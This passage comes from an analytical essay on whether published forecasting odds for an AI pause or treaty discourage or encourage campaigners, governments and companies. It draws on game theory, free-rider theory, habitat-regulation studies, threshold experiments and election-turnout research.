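A side that expects its rival to build should build too, since losing six units is better than losing ten. A side that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back, since building alone loses one unit on average. With these numbers, holding back is better only if the chance that the rival will build is below 20%. If both sides relied on a website's forecast of that chance, they would both hold back at 15% and both build at 25%, and either outcome would seem to confirm the forecast.

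The result depends heavily on the 50% risk of disaster, which Grace chose for illustration. If the risk is below 45% and the other numbers stay the same, building is better whatever the rival does, so forecasts about the rival don't matter. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5–10%. Two governments that accepted that figure, and valued the outcomes as the game does, would race even if each trusted the other to hold back. But Grace notes that her payoffs are made up. If the loss from extinction is far more than ten times the cost of building, a much smaller risk would make each side's choice depend on what it expects the other to do.

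Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who commented on Sharpe's essay, doubted that companies are in this position. Human extinction would kill their founders and staff, and the benefits of AI would spread well beyond whichever company developed it first. In his view, companies keep going mainly because they think the risk is worth taking. If so, changing their estimate of the danger would slow them more than changing their expectations of rivals.

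### Published numbers and talk of inevitability

These writers are complaining about a general attitude. PauseAI likewise calls "a pause is impossible" a self-fulfilling belief and a major reason why no one tries, but it doesn't blame any particular forecast. Far fewer posts make this argument about numerical probabilities, and the ones that come closest are about something other than a pause.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* deals with published probabilities of disasters. Predicting a low chance of a disaster can make it more likely, presumably because people take fewer precautions, while predicting a high chance can make it less likely. Low odds on a treaty would instead be self-fulfilling if they reduced advocates' efforts. A website that gave low odds for both an AI catastrophe and an AI treaty might therefore discourage campaigners in two ways, by suggesting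 that a treaty is unnecessary and that it is unachievable.

In Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted*, one speaker criticises the scenario *AI 2027*, saying it was a shame that so much research had gone into a "very neat narrative". The speaker would have preferred an account of what drives AI progress and what readers could do to change its direction. That is close to saying that the forecast left people feeling powerless, but *AI 2027* is a detailed story and may affect readers quite differently from a percentage on a website.

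A forecast's effect on readers should depend on what they believed beforehand. Someone who has always heard that an AI treaty is impossible may be encouraged to learn that forecasters gave it a 40% chance by 2040, while someone who had assumed a treaty was likely would be disappointed. Grace's account suggests that many people in AI safety once believed the chance was close to zero.

A campaigner's impression of the prospects for restraint could also depend on which forecasting question they read. In mid-2025, forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that a leading company would announce a pause on its large training runs before 2026, while Metaculus also showed a 10% chance that three or more companies would jointly promise to limit their models' capabilities by the same date.

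Readers may also treat low odds as zero. Grace suspected that people who think about AI risk tend to regard any force as either overwhelming or worthless, so that a delay that cannot last forever counts as "essentially zero time". Readers with that habit will probably treat a 4% chance as no chance, so publishing a forecast that low would have much the same effect on them as telling them a treaty is impossible.

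### The silence before 2022

Supporters of the discouragement argument can point out that, for a long time, people who feared AI hardly ever called for a halt. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, says it was "almost unheard of" before 2022 for them to demand strict regulation immediately. Among the exceptions was Brian Tomasik, an essayist interested in reducing suffering, who wrote in favour of international cooperation on AI in 2013, though he suspected that technical research was the better use of money.

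Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and perhaps the most influential writer on AI risk, answered questions from an anonymous group in September 2021, and MIRI published the transcript that November. Asked whether his grim outlook came from technical problems or from failures of coordination, he said technical problems. Another participant objected that humanity's inability to agree not to build AGI sounded like a coordination problem. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, but "Earth was never going to go down that route."

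In a preface to the transcript, Yudkowsky credited the researcher Andrew Critch with reminding him that such gloom can be self-fulfilling, because "if people think successful coordination is impossible, they won't try to coordinate". He added that he thought some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and urged others who felt the same to work with them.

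The transcript shows Yudkowsky, a leading figure, dismissing a worldwide halt as unachievable. But when a participant asked about stirring up public fear to slow the research, most of his objections had little to do with the chance of success. He asked what a delay would be for "if we all die at the end", since he expected alignment to remain unsolved. He also worried that opportunistic officials would use the public's fear to justify building AGI before their rivals. Someone with those beliefs would have had little reason to campaign for a short pause even if it had been easy to get.

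Grace heard many other reasons for inaction. People feared that slowing down in the United States would hand the lead to more reckless developers elsewhere. Some had friends at AI companies and saw a campaign against the companies' work as a betrayal. Others hoped that advanced AI would arrive soon enough to extend their own lives. Some assumed that a small team could build AGI on ordinary computers, which would leave governments nothing practical to restrict, or that AI would go from unimpressive to superhuman too quickly for anyone to organise. These assumptions do not fully explain why so few people called for a pause, because researchers who expected slower progress and a need for huge amounts of computing power rarely called for one either.

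Barnett attributes the change after 2022 mostly to more capable AI and greater public attention. MIRI's strategy update gives a similar explanation, listing the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 among the developments that widened the range of acceptable views. Before then, campaigners would have had to ask politicians to halt a technology few of them had used because of a danger few had heard of. Low attention also explains why the general public was silent, since people could hardly have lost hope in a pause they had never considered.

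The timing does not fit that explanation perfectly. Grace's essay appeared about three weeks after ChatGPT, but she had been making the argument in conversation for months, and a LessWrong post in April 2022 had also called for efforts to slow AI down. Some specialists evidently changed their minds before the public took notice. Grace thought her arguments had helped, but her only evidence was her impression that people had moved towards her views while she was making them.

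Pessimism also persisted after the public became interested. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, Elmore said that the institute would never have published its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause if it had listened to the AI safety community. She thought the community had badly misjudged the public, since polls soon afterwards found wide support for regulating AI and mostly favourable views of a six-month pause. Those polls measured public opinion, however, and the community was right if it doubted that the companies would stop. No leading laboratory paused for six months in response to the letter.

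By 2023, Yudkowsky was demanding an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, less than two years after dismissing a worldwide shutdown of computing progress. He may have changed his position because he came to think a moratorium had a better chance, or because he had lost hope in everything else.

Pessimism probably kept some specialists quiet, and their silence mattered because few other people were thinking about the problem. The larger change came when AI improved and the public noticed. Published forecasts could not have contributed to the earlier silence, because forecasting sites only began offering odds on AI pauses in 2023.

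### When the pessimists are right

It is sensible to abandon a campaign that cannot succeed. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that studies digital policy, dismissed Anthropic's June 2026 call for the option of a pause as unachievable. It argued that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. The United States, China, Russia, India and others would be unlikely to trust each other enough, or to let outsiders inspect their most advanced systems. Even if inspectors caught a large state cheating, the others could not force it to stop. The group had previously tried to set up a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found it easier to design the institution than to persuade rival states to commit to it.

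*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues on more theoretical grounds that a rational government would refuse to pause however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. Countries often keep agreements because they would lose future cooperation if they cheated, but the first country to build a superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage and no longer need anyone's cooperation. Other countries also couldn't be sure of catching a country that cheated in time, because work on a dangerous system can look like ordinary or even safety research.

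One reader replied that a country that cheats on a pause may also suffer, because it could lose control of the AI it builds. The reader argued that this would remove much of the temptation to cheat, and that a pause would give everyone time to reduce the risk. The reader also thought inspectors could check for advanced chip factories and giant data centres. The author answered that the danger depends on what a system can do, and that limits on computing power may not control this if researchers find more efficient methods.

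If these objections are correct, low odds are accurate and publishing them does little harm, because no amount of campaigning would have produced a treaty. But some of the obstacles depend on effort and belief. Better inspection methods need money and researchers, and governments that distrust each other act partly on forecasts of each other's behaviour. A pessimist who cites distrust may correctly predict that there will be no treaty, even though different expectations could change the situation.

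Other people would stay out of the campaign whatever the odds. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), doubts that a global pause could achieve its supporters' goals, and would oppose even one that could, because enforcing it could raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. A higher forecast might make such opponents work harder against a pause.

### Why campaign at 4% or 15%?

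Low odds do not make effort worthless. What counts is how far the effort raises the odds and how much is at stake. Suppose that a campaign costs $1 million and raises the chance of a treaty from 4% to 4.1%. Suppose also that the treaty would cut the risk of human extinction by five percentage points. The expected benefit is then

0.001 × 0.05 × 8 billion people = 400,000 lives,

at $2.50 each. If the campaign were a thousand times less effective, each life would still cost only $2,500. Raising the chance from 50% to 50.1% would be worth exactly the same, so a donor who rejects the campaign merely because 4% is a low number has made a mistake.

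The donor can still learn something from published forecasts about how much a campaign is likely to achieve. If a good campaign multiplies a treaty's odds (the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No) by 1.1, a treaty that starts at 50% gains about 2.4 percentage points, one that starts at 4% gains about 0.4, and one that starts at 1% gains about 0.1. On this assumption, moving money away from the least likely treaties is reasonable unless those treaties have higher stakes.

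Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long worked on AI risk, replied to Elmore in the comments on Sharpe's essay that campaigns can also do damage when they fail. If the United States slowed down without a binding international agreement, he argued, its lead over China would shrink, leaving less room to slow down later, when it would matter more. He advised campaigners to be wary of intermediate goals that make a global agreement only slightly more likely but leave the world much worse off if there isn't one. Another commenter replied that China might slow down too, either because it felt less pressure or because it had been copying American models.

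To include Shulman's warning in the calculation, suppose that the $1 million campaign adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction whenever no treaty follows. If the chance of a treaty is 4.1%, the average harm is about 0.0096 points, nearly twice the benefit of 0.005 points. If the chance were 64%, the average harm would be about 0.0036 points and the campaign would be worthwhile. A group that pushes for a unilateral pause should therefore take low odds more seriously than one that follows Shulman's recommendation and asks only for an agreement between states.

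David Gould, a maths teacher and founding director of PauseAI Australia, campaigns for a pause treaty he thinks is unlikely. His "gut feeling from the start" was that it had about a 15% chance. Events have since raised his estimate, but he says it is still nowhere near 50%. In early 2025 he began emailing Australian politicians and sometimes meeting them, and found that direct contact worked, though "way too gradually". Australia has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China, and he hopes it can influence both.

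Gould's circumstances help explain why low odds don't stop him. He says he has no technical skills or capital, so he can think of nothing else he could do that would have more impact. A machine-learning researcher or a foundation has other options, and might reasonably choose one of them given the same 15% odds. Gould also says his volunteers would carry on if PauseAI's global organisation stopped for a time, although they would be better off with its money and support. Losing discouraged funders might therefore weaken a volunteer campaign without ending it.

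Larger campaigns have also grown while the published odds were low. In October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* counts more than 700 early signatories, including Nobel laureates, and calls the statement an escalation from the six-month pause campaigners requested in 2023. Forecasters at the time thought it very unlikely that even one leading company would announce a pause by the end of the year. In 2026, well over a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" within months of Kalshi pricing a company pause at 13%.

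These campaigns make it hard to believe that low odds stop advocacy altogether. They are weaker evidence against a partial effect, because signing a statement takes only a few minutes and many signatories may never have seen a forecast. Lists of signatories also leave out people who gave up after reading a low forecast, so no one knows how many more would have signed, or gone on to the slower work of lobbying, if the odds had been higher.

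## The case that high odds encourage free-riding

A treaty that prevented an AI catastrophe would protect everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Someone who reads that a treaty is likely may therefore decide to free-ride, leaving other people to do the campaigning and pay for it.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily work together to further it, contrary to a common assumption. All the workers in an industry gain from higher wages, for example, but each gets them with or without paying union dues, and one person's dues hardly affect the result. Self-interested workers will therefore keep their money, even if they all agree on the goal. Olson thought that a large group could escape this problem only by forcing its members to contribute or by offering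 contributors some separate reward. Small groups often manage some voluntary effort, though usually too little, and the members with the most at stake tend to contribute more than their share.

The free-rider problem exists whatever the odds of success, since one worker's dues make little difference to any strike, hopeless or promising. A forecast matters because it is evidence of what other people are doing, and high odds suggest that enough of them are already contributing.

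At worst, high odds on an AI treaty would simultaneously lead supporters to relax, governments to wait for others to bear the burden of restraint, developers to rush to finish their work before the limits took effect, and opponents to organise to block the treaty. Only the first two are free-riding, but all four would make a treaty less likely or less useful.

### Supporters and their money

Supporters have good reason to relax when success is nearly certain. If a good campaign multiplies a treaty's odds by 1.1, it raises the treaty's probability by only about a third as much at 90% as at 50%. Below 50%, however, supporters have more reason to work hard as the forecast rises, because on the same assumption the campaign adds 1.1 percentage points at 13% and 2.3 at 40%. Nearly all published forecasts for AI pauses and treaties have been below 50%, so a supporter who relaxed because of them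 would usually be making a mistake.

That conclusion could be wrong if the amount of useful work is limited. Once several groups have drafted a model treaty and briefed the relevant officials, another group may add little, even if the treaty's chances are only 40%.

Unselfish people can free-ride too. A foundation that wants to prevent disasters may move its money to pandemic prevention if it thinks other donors will pay for the treaty campaign. If several foundations reason this way without consulting each other, the campaign loses more money than any of them intended.

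Volunteers are harder to predict. Olson wrote mainly about groups with economic aims, such as unions and cartels, and thought his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic or religious groups. People like David Gould, who campaigns for a treaty he thinks unlikely, already contribute despite the calculation that keeps Olson's workers from paying union dues. High odds might encourage them.

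### Governments waiting for one another

No world government can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to make membership worthwhile for each country. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem with two mathematical models. In both, treaties could do little better than no cooperation when many countries shared a resource.

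Barrett (1998) explained why with a simpler model in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. Suppose there are three countries, and each one that shows restraint gives up 2.5 units but provides 1 unit to every country, including itself. If all three show restraint, each gains 3 units and gives up 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they stop too. Each country knows that it would therefore gain nothing by leaving, so all three stay.

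If ten countries all show restraint, each gains a net 7.5 units. If one leaves, the other nine still gain 6.5 each, so they have no reason to stop. The country that left gets 9 units without restraining itself. Others will notice and leave too, until only three show restraint and the other seven free-ride on them.

The remaining countries could threaten to abandon the treaty if any country leaves, but doing so would hurt them, so nobody would believe the threat. Barrett concluded that a treaty can keep all of the world's roughly 200 countries cooperating only when the total gains from cooperation are small. The exceptions have another way to discourage free-riders. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable penalty.

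In this model, free-riding benefits a country only when it expects the others to carry on without it. A high published chance of an AI treaty could lead a country with a modest AI industry to expect this. The country could then stay out while the leading powers restrained their companies, enjoy the lower risk of a catastrophe, and welcome any developers who wanted to move there.

The United States and China have less opportunity to wait for others to act. In Barrett's model with two countries, neither can free-ride, because a cost high enough to tempt one to leave is also too high for the other to bear alone. Whether AI is closer to the two-country model or the ten-country one depends on how many countries can build dangerous systems, and that number will probably grow as the technology spreads.

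### Hurrying to beat a limit

Some of the best evidence that people rush to act before a rule applies to them comes from American forests. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 prevents landowners from damaging the habitat of an endangered animal that lives on their land, but doesn't restrict them before the animal arrives. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines and can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home, so the owner of an old pine forest near existing colonies had a reason to cut it down before the birds came. Protecting habitat for one colony could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

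*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether owners did this, using 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that government surveyors visited in 1984 and 1990. Owners cut 385 of the plots between the two visits. Lueck and Michael measured the risk of regulation by the number of woodpecker colonies near each plot, and adjusted for land quality and the trees' age, species and value.

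Owners with more woodpecker colonies nearby were more likely to cut their trees. The estimated chance that a 50-year-old stand would be cut over the six years was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171, the average in the part of the state with the most woodpeckers. Owners there also cut their trees at an age about three years younger than owners did where the birds were scarce. Lueck and Michael suspected that a few owners had made large changes while most made none. One owner, Ben Cone, who became famous for his fight with the wildlife agency, began cutting his pines at 40 years instead of 80.

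The study estimated that owners had cut 5,000 to 15,000 extra acres to avoid regulation, less than 2% of the suitable private forest in the region. Those acres might have supported 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The law also stopped owners from cutting trees where woodpeckers already lived, and Lueck and Michael could not tell whether it had saved more habitat than it had caused owners to destroy. The study was observational, so forests near many colonies may have differed from others in ways that the adjustments missed.

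Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early cutting in North Carolina in the 1990s. By then, the government had roughly halved the area of old pine that owners had to protect for each bird colony, and had begun promising some owners no further restrictions if they looked after the birds they already had. The change in behaviour fits the idea that people rush when they expect a rule to be expensive, and relax when it becomes milder or more predictable.

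These owners were responding to the general risk of regulation, but other studies and reports describe responses to particular announcements. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, estimated that owners of habitat land developed it about a year earlier after events likely to make them fear restrictions. The land also lost value when the authorities published a map of the habitat. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, cutting down mature pines after officials told them that mapmakers were looking for areas to protect. And when the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they usually did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

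An AI company could behave similarly. If it expected a ban on new large training runs next year, it might start its largest run now, hoping that the rule would exempt finished models. It might also want to be ahead when the pause began, because a pause that stopped everyone's progress would preserve its lead.

But AI companies have less room to speed up than the landowners did, because the leading companies are already racing each other, whereas a landowner could leave a forest standing for another thirty years. A likely treaty could even slow some of their work, since a data centre takes years to pay for itself and a ban might leave it idle before then. High odds of a limit next year are therefore more likely to cause a rush than high odds of one in 2040.

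The wording of the treaty would matter too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as an unusual increase in a developer's use of computing power. Once such an agreement was in force, a developer that hurried could trigger the slowdown sooner, but the agreement would not prevent a rush during negotiations.

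### Opponents

Supporters of a treaty are numerous and scattered, while its likely opponents include a few large companies with a lot to lose. Olson's theory predicts that the companies will find it easier to organise. If a high forecast makes both sides take a treaty more seriously, the opponents could respond faster and spend more, even if the public broadly supports the treaty.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the reaction to Anthropic's proposal in June 2026. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, suggested that Anthropic wanted the government to protect its market position and was using warnings about risk to suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether the company was trying to freeze the competition while it was ahead. Three days before publishing the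 proposal, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, which made such suspicions easy to raise.

These critics were responding to the proposal, and Kalshi's price for a company pause was only 10% to 13% that week, so opposition can evidently start when the odds are low. Higher odds might still turn public criticism into expensive lobbying, but could also persuade some companies that a treaty was coming anyway and that they should help write it.

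### Waiting for political will

Some people who favour a pause think political support for one will arrive without much campaigning. They expect voters to become alarmed and demand action as AI takes jobs and starts to seem both capable and alien, and they expect politicians to respond. On this view, campaigners should mainly have a good treaty ready for that moment. Like a high forecast, this belief suggests that other people, or the effects of AI, will persuade the public.

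Calls for a pause grew after ChatGPT, and better AI seems to have caused more of that growth than campaigners did, which gives this belief some support.

But the support may come too late. By the time AI is causing widespread unemployment, a company could already be building a system that nobody can control. A president can issue an executive order in a day, but a treaty takes much longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June proposal, points out that countries needed decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms-control agreements, and warns that AI development will not leave that much time. The Fudan analysis adds that AI could go through several generations during the negotiations, so the treaty might regulate obsolete systems.

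The dates in a forecast also matter to people who are waiting for political will. Metaculus gives a 40% chance of a US–China treaty by 2040, but more than half of that probability is for a treaty after 2030, which is too late for anyone who expects dangerous AI before then.

### When high odds make joining easier

A country or company free-rides because it would rather others stop than stop itself. Anthropic has described its own position differently, writing that it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers did the same and there were a way to check that they had. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would accomplish much less and would mainly change which company was in front.

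Economists call this an assurance problem. Each party is willing to act if it is confident that the others will, so their efforts are strategic complements. Suppose that preparing for a joint pause, by negotiating terms and letting inspectors in, costs a company 1 unit, and the pause would be worth 8 units to it. If the pause has a 5% chance of success, the expected benefit is 0.4 units, so the company stays out. If the chance is 40%, the expected benefit is 3.2 units, so the company takes part, which makes the pause even more likely.

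But a forecast cannot provide all the assurance that Anthropic wants. A company that reads of a 90% chance of a pause still doesn't know whether its rival has stopped. Anthropic calls the incentive to cheat secretly "enormous", because the company that kept going could take the lead, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The Internet Governance Project expects both companies and governments to cheat. If they can do so without being caught, a forecast that everyone else will stop makes cheating more attractive. Reliable inspection would turn the free-riding problem into an assurance problem, and high odds of a pause could persuade governments and companies to pay for it.

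Anthropic also might not keep its word. Fudan University calls Anthropic's willingness to take part vague and notes that the company released two advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the proposal. The releases did not break the pledge, since no other company had stopped. Anthropic later paused some training for several weeks without waiting for its rivals, so its condition seems to apply only to longer or broader pauses.

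### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested when groups can overcome the temptation to free-ride. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid all ten members €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group bought too few chips. Before buying, the students made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of how many chips they would buy themselves.

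Some groups knew that avoiding the loss would take 150 chips. If each student bought 15, each would finish with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. Once the others had bought their share, a student who bought one chip too few would save €1 but lose €15. Eight of ten such groups avoided the loss. So did all ten groups that knew the number of chips but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

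Other groups knew only that the required number was somewhere between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel determined the exact number after they had bought their chips. All twenty of these groups suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen had bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain, and the other four had reduced the risk to between 80% and 93%. On average, the groups bought about 80 chips, although their members had proposed a target of about 167.

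The students' choices made financial sense. Within that range, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. An expensive chip cost €0.95 after the €0.05 that came back. The ten members together gained more than the chip cost, but the buyer lost money.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the uncertainty about how many chips were needed to avoid catastrophe. When the number was between 145 and 155, each extra chip in that range was worth buying because it lowered the risk by ten percentage points, a reduction worth €1.50. Four of ten groups avoided catastrophe for certain, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, each chip was worth only €0.75, and every group failed. The small increase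 in uncertainty had turned an assurance problem back into a free-riding problem.

The students' promises also became less reliable. When they knew how many chips they needed, 98% bought at least as many as they had promised, but only 18% did when the range was 100 to 200. Students in the groups that didn't know the exact number said afterwards that they had used their proposals and promises mainly to get others to contribute.

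Like published forecasts, the promises in these experiments gave each student information about what the others were likely to do, but nobody saw an actual forecast. Expecting others to contribute did little good unless the students knew exactly what was needed. The same may be true of forecasts about treaties, though governments differ greatly from students playing for a few euros.

AI looks more like the uncertain version of the game. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, and expert opinions vary far more widely than the game's range of 140 to 160 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg also warn that early signs of a climate tipping point may come too late, and a frightening AI accident may likewise come too late to settle the matter. On the other hand, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews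 evidence that groups facing an uncertain danger point still cooperate more than groups facing none.

Negotiators could create a clear threshold of their own by having a treaty take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it. Each would then know that its ratification was essential. Wagman's agreed warning signs are also meant to set a threshold, but crossing it would not automatically bring disaster the way falling short of 150 chips did. A treaty would therefore need its own penalties, like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

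### Different readers of the same number

The leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China probably come closest to facing an assurance problem. There are few of them, each can wreck a pause by refusing to join, and none can safely rely on the others to pause without it. Higher forecast odds of a pause should make them more willing to take part if inspection works, but may make them more willing to cheat if it doesn't.

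Smaller countries and foundations with other good uses for their money are more likely to free-ride, the countries because a treaty could go ahead without most of them. High odds could lead volunteers to do more or less, depending on whether they need hope or need to feel needed. Determined opponents will probably work harder as a treaty becomes more likely, at least until it seems unstoppable, and developers will hurry only if they expect to finish before the limit applies.

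A forecasting website shows funders and governments the same number. When Polymarket advertised a 40% chance of an Anthropic pause in October 2026, the company's supporters, rivals and investors could all see it. If a higher forecast for a treaty makes Washington and Beijing slightly more willing to negotiate, that could outweigh a large loss of enthusiasm among campaigners, because a treaty cannot happen without those two governments. But campaigners and donors are probably more likely than heads of government to look at forecasting websites. If only campaigners and donors respond, a higher forecast could reduce support for the treaty without bringing either government closer to signing.

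## Evidence on whether published odds change behaviour

All of these reactions may be too weak to matter. *When Predictions Become News*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems about CNN's partnership with Kalshi, argues this about American elections. Published odds might draw voters towards the favourite, or keep the favourite's supporters at home because victory looks safe. The essay argues that if either effect were strong, results would be far more chaotic, whereas party loyalty and the economy explain most of them. When researchers have tried to change voters' beliefs about how close a race is, the effects on behaviour have been "consistently modest".

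The essayist therefore expects published odds to matter only in extremely close elections, and worries more about the accusations that will follow suspicious price moves. The essayist also discloses consulting income from a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look at the studies themselves. None of them concerns a treaty, and some are less precise than the essay suggests.

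A forecast affects a treaty only if readers believe it, act on the belief, and change the result by acting. Most of the studies test one or two of these conditions.

### Do readers believe the number?

People revise their beliefs when they see a forecast, but rarely all the way to the published number. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) gave 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected vote share, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. An expected 55% of the vote, for example, was equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the 87% chance put the candidate's chance of winning at 70% on average, while those who saw only the 55% vote share put it at 60%.

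The probability changed readers' beliefs more than the vote share did, but their own estimates were still much closer to 50% than the probability they were shown. If they respond the same way to a 4% forecast for an AI treaty, they will think the treaty is more likely than the forecasters do. Katja Grace suspected that people who think about AI risk do the opposite and treat a small chance as no chance.

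Readers also confused the chance of winning with the size of the win. Those who saw the 87% expected the candidate to get about 65% of the vote, a landslide. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only a probability seem to have mistaken it for a vote share. A treaty has no vote share, so this mistake should not affect treaty forecasts.

Real polls change beliefs too. Before the 2010 US governor elections, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues asked voters in 13 states how likely it was that fewer than 100 votes would decide their race (*One in a Million*, 2017). The median answer was 10%, far above the historical rate. The researchers then showed each voter either the closest or the most one-sided recent poll. The close poll raised the perceived chance of such a narrow result by 2.5 percentage points on average, and by 7.3 points among voters who changed their answer.

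Whether people trust a forecast depends partly on whether they already agree with it. For *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a forecasting website for the 2022 governors' elections and recruited 1,327 people in 15 states, about 1,000 of whom viewed a forecast. When asked why they trusted or distrusted it, a quarter said that it matched what they already knew or believed, which was the most common reason for trust. If readers of treaty forecasts are similar, a forecast that gives a treaty a 4% chance will mainly convince people who already thought one was unlikely, and will change few minds.

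Traders may react to forecasts faster and more strongly than voters do. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives, based on a misinterpretation of partial vote counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' price on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50%, and that interest rates on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts attributed the rise in rates to fears of inflation under a Republican House. The forecast may not have caused all of this, since traders could see the same misleading vote counts, but if it did, it moved prices within minutes.

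### Do voters turn out for a close race?

According to a well-known theory, a person will vote if PB + D > C. P is the chance that their vote decides the election, B is how much they gain if their side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing their duty, and C is the time and trouble of voting. A forecast that makes the race look close raises a voter's estimate of P. In a large election P is tiny even when the race is close, so closeness should hardly affect a voter who estimates P correctly. But the median answer of 10% suggests that most voters overestimate P, so closeness could still influence them.

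Testing whether expecting a close election makes people more likely to vote requires an experiment, or something like one, because survey correlations can mislead. From 1952 to 2008, Americans who expected a close presidential election were 7 percentage points more likely to vote in it. But Fowler, a political scientist, found that they were also 7 points more likely to have voted in the previous presidential election, which their opinion of the current race cannot have caused. Regular voters may be more inclined to call any election close, perhaps because that justifies the effort of voting.

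*Pivotality and Turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2014) describes an experiment that followed a rare tie. In November 2010, the two candidates for a seat in the Massachusetts House of Representatives received 6,587 votes each, so the state held the election again the following May. In the last three days before the new election, student volunteers telephoned registered voters. They reminded one randomly chosen group of the date. They gave another group the same reminder but added that the last election had ended in a tie, that one more vote would have decided it, and that the new race would probably be close too. Only 41% of voters in a separate survey knew about the tie, so this was news to many people.

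Voters in the group chosen to hear about the tie were 0.6 percentage points more likely to vote than those in the reminder group. Only about a fifth of the calls succeeded, so most of the people chosen to hear about the tie never did. Among the 936 people who spoke to a caller, the difference was 1.2 points, with a margin of error of almost six points. *When Predictions Become News* calls this the cleanest test available. The comparison is clean, but the sample is too small to distinguish no effect from an increase of five points.

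Fowler also reports a much larger effect, 18.5 points, among people who had voted often in the past but did not know about the new election. This result could easily be a fluke, because the group had only 139 people and the researchers had also looked at several other groups. If the effect is real, news about closeness has the most effect on people who are already active. Volunteers and donors in an AI campaign are more like these frequent voters than like the general public.

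Gerber and colleagues had far more data. In their 2010 experiment, voters who came to believe the race was close were no more likely to vote. To look for smaller effects, the researchers sent postcards with poll results to about 80,000 households before the 2014 elections for governor. As in 2010, some people were shown the closest poll and others the most one-sided. The results rule out the close poll increasing turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points compared with the one-sided poll.

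That limit applies to the average effect across everyone who received a card, including people who didn't read it. If only a third read it, an effect of more than two points on those who did would still fit the data. The 2010 voters answered questions about their polls, so they had certainly seen them. But there were far fewer of these voters, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

### Close polls in Switzerland

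The best evidence against the sceptics comes from Geneva, where about 90% of voters vote by post and officials count the envelopes every day. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) compared these daily counts with the release of the last national poll before each of 52 referendum days. The poll usually came out eleven days before the vote, when some people had already voted.

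Turnout was about the same before a poll's release whether the poll would be close or one-sided, but it rose faster afterwards if the poll was close. When the losing side's share in the poll was 7.65 points higher, a typical difference between referendums, turnout rose by an extra 0.4 points on each of the next three days, or about 1.2 points in all. Political advertising also increased after a close poll, but only from the third day, too late to explain the first extra ballots.

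Some people may just have voted earlier. Turnout stayed higher until the day of the referendum, which suggests that most of the extra votes came from people who would not otherwise have voted, but the evidence for a lasting increase is weaker than for the jump in the first three days. Bursztyn and colleagues also found that close polls raised turnout more in cantons where local newspapers covered the polls more. This was true even of coverage in papers published mainly for readers in another canton, whose editors had little reason to respond to local interest in the vote.

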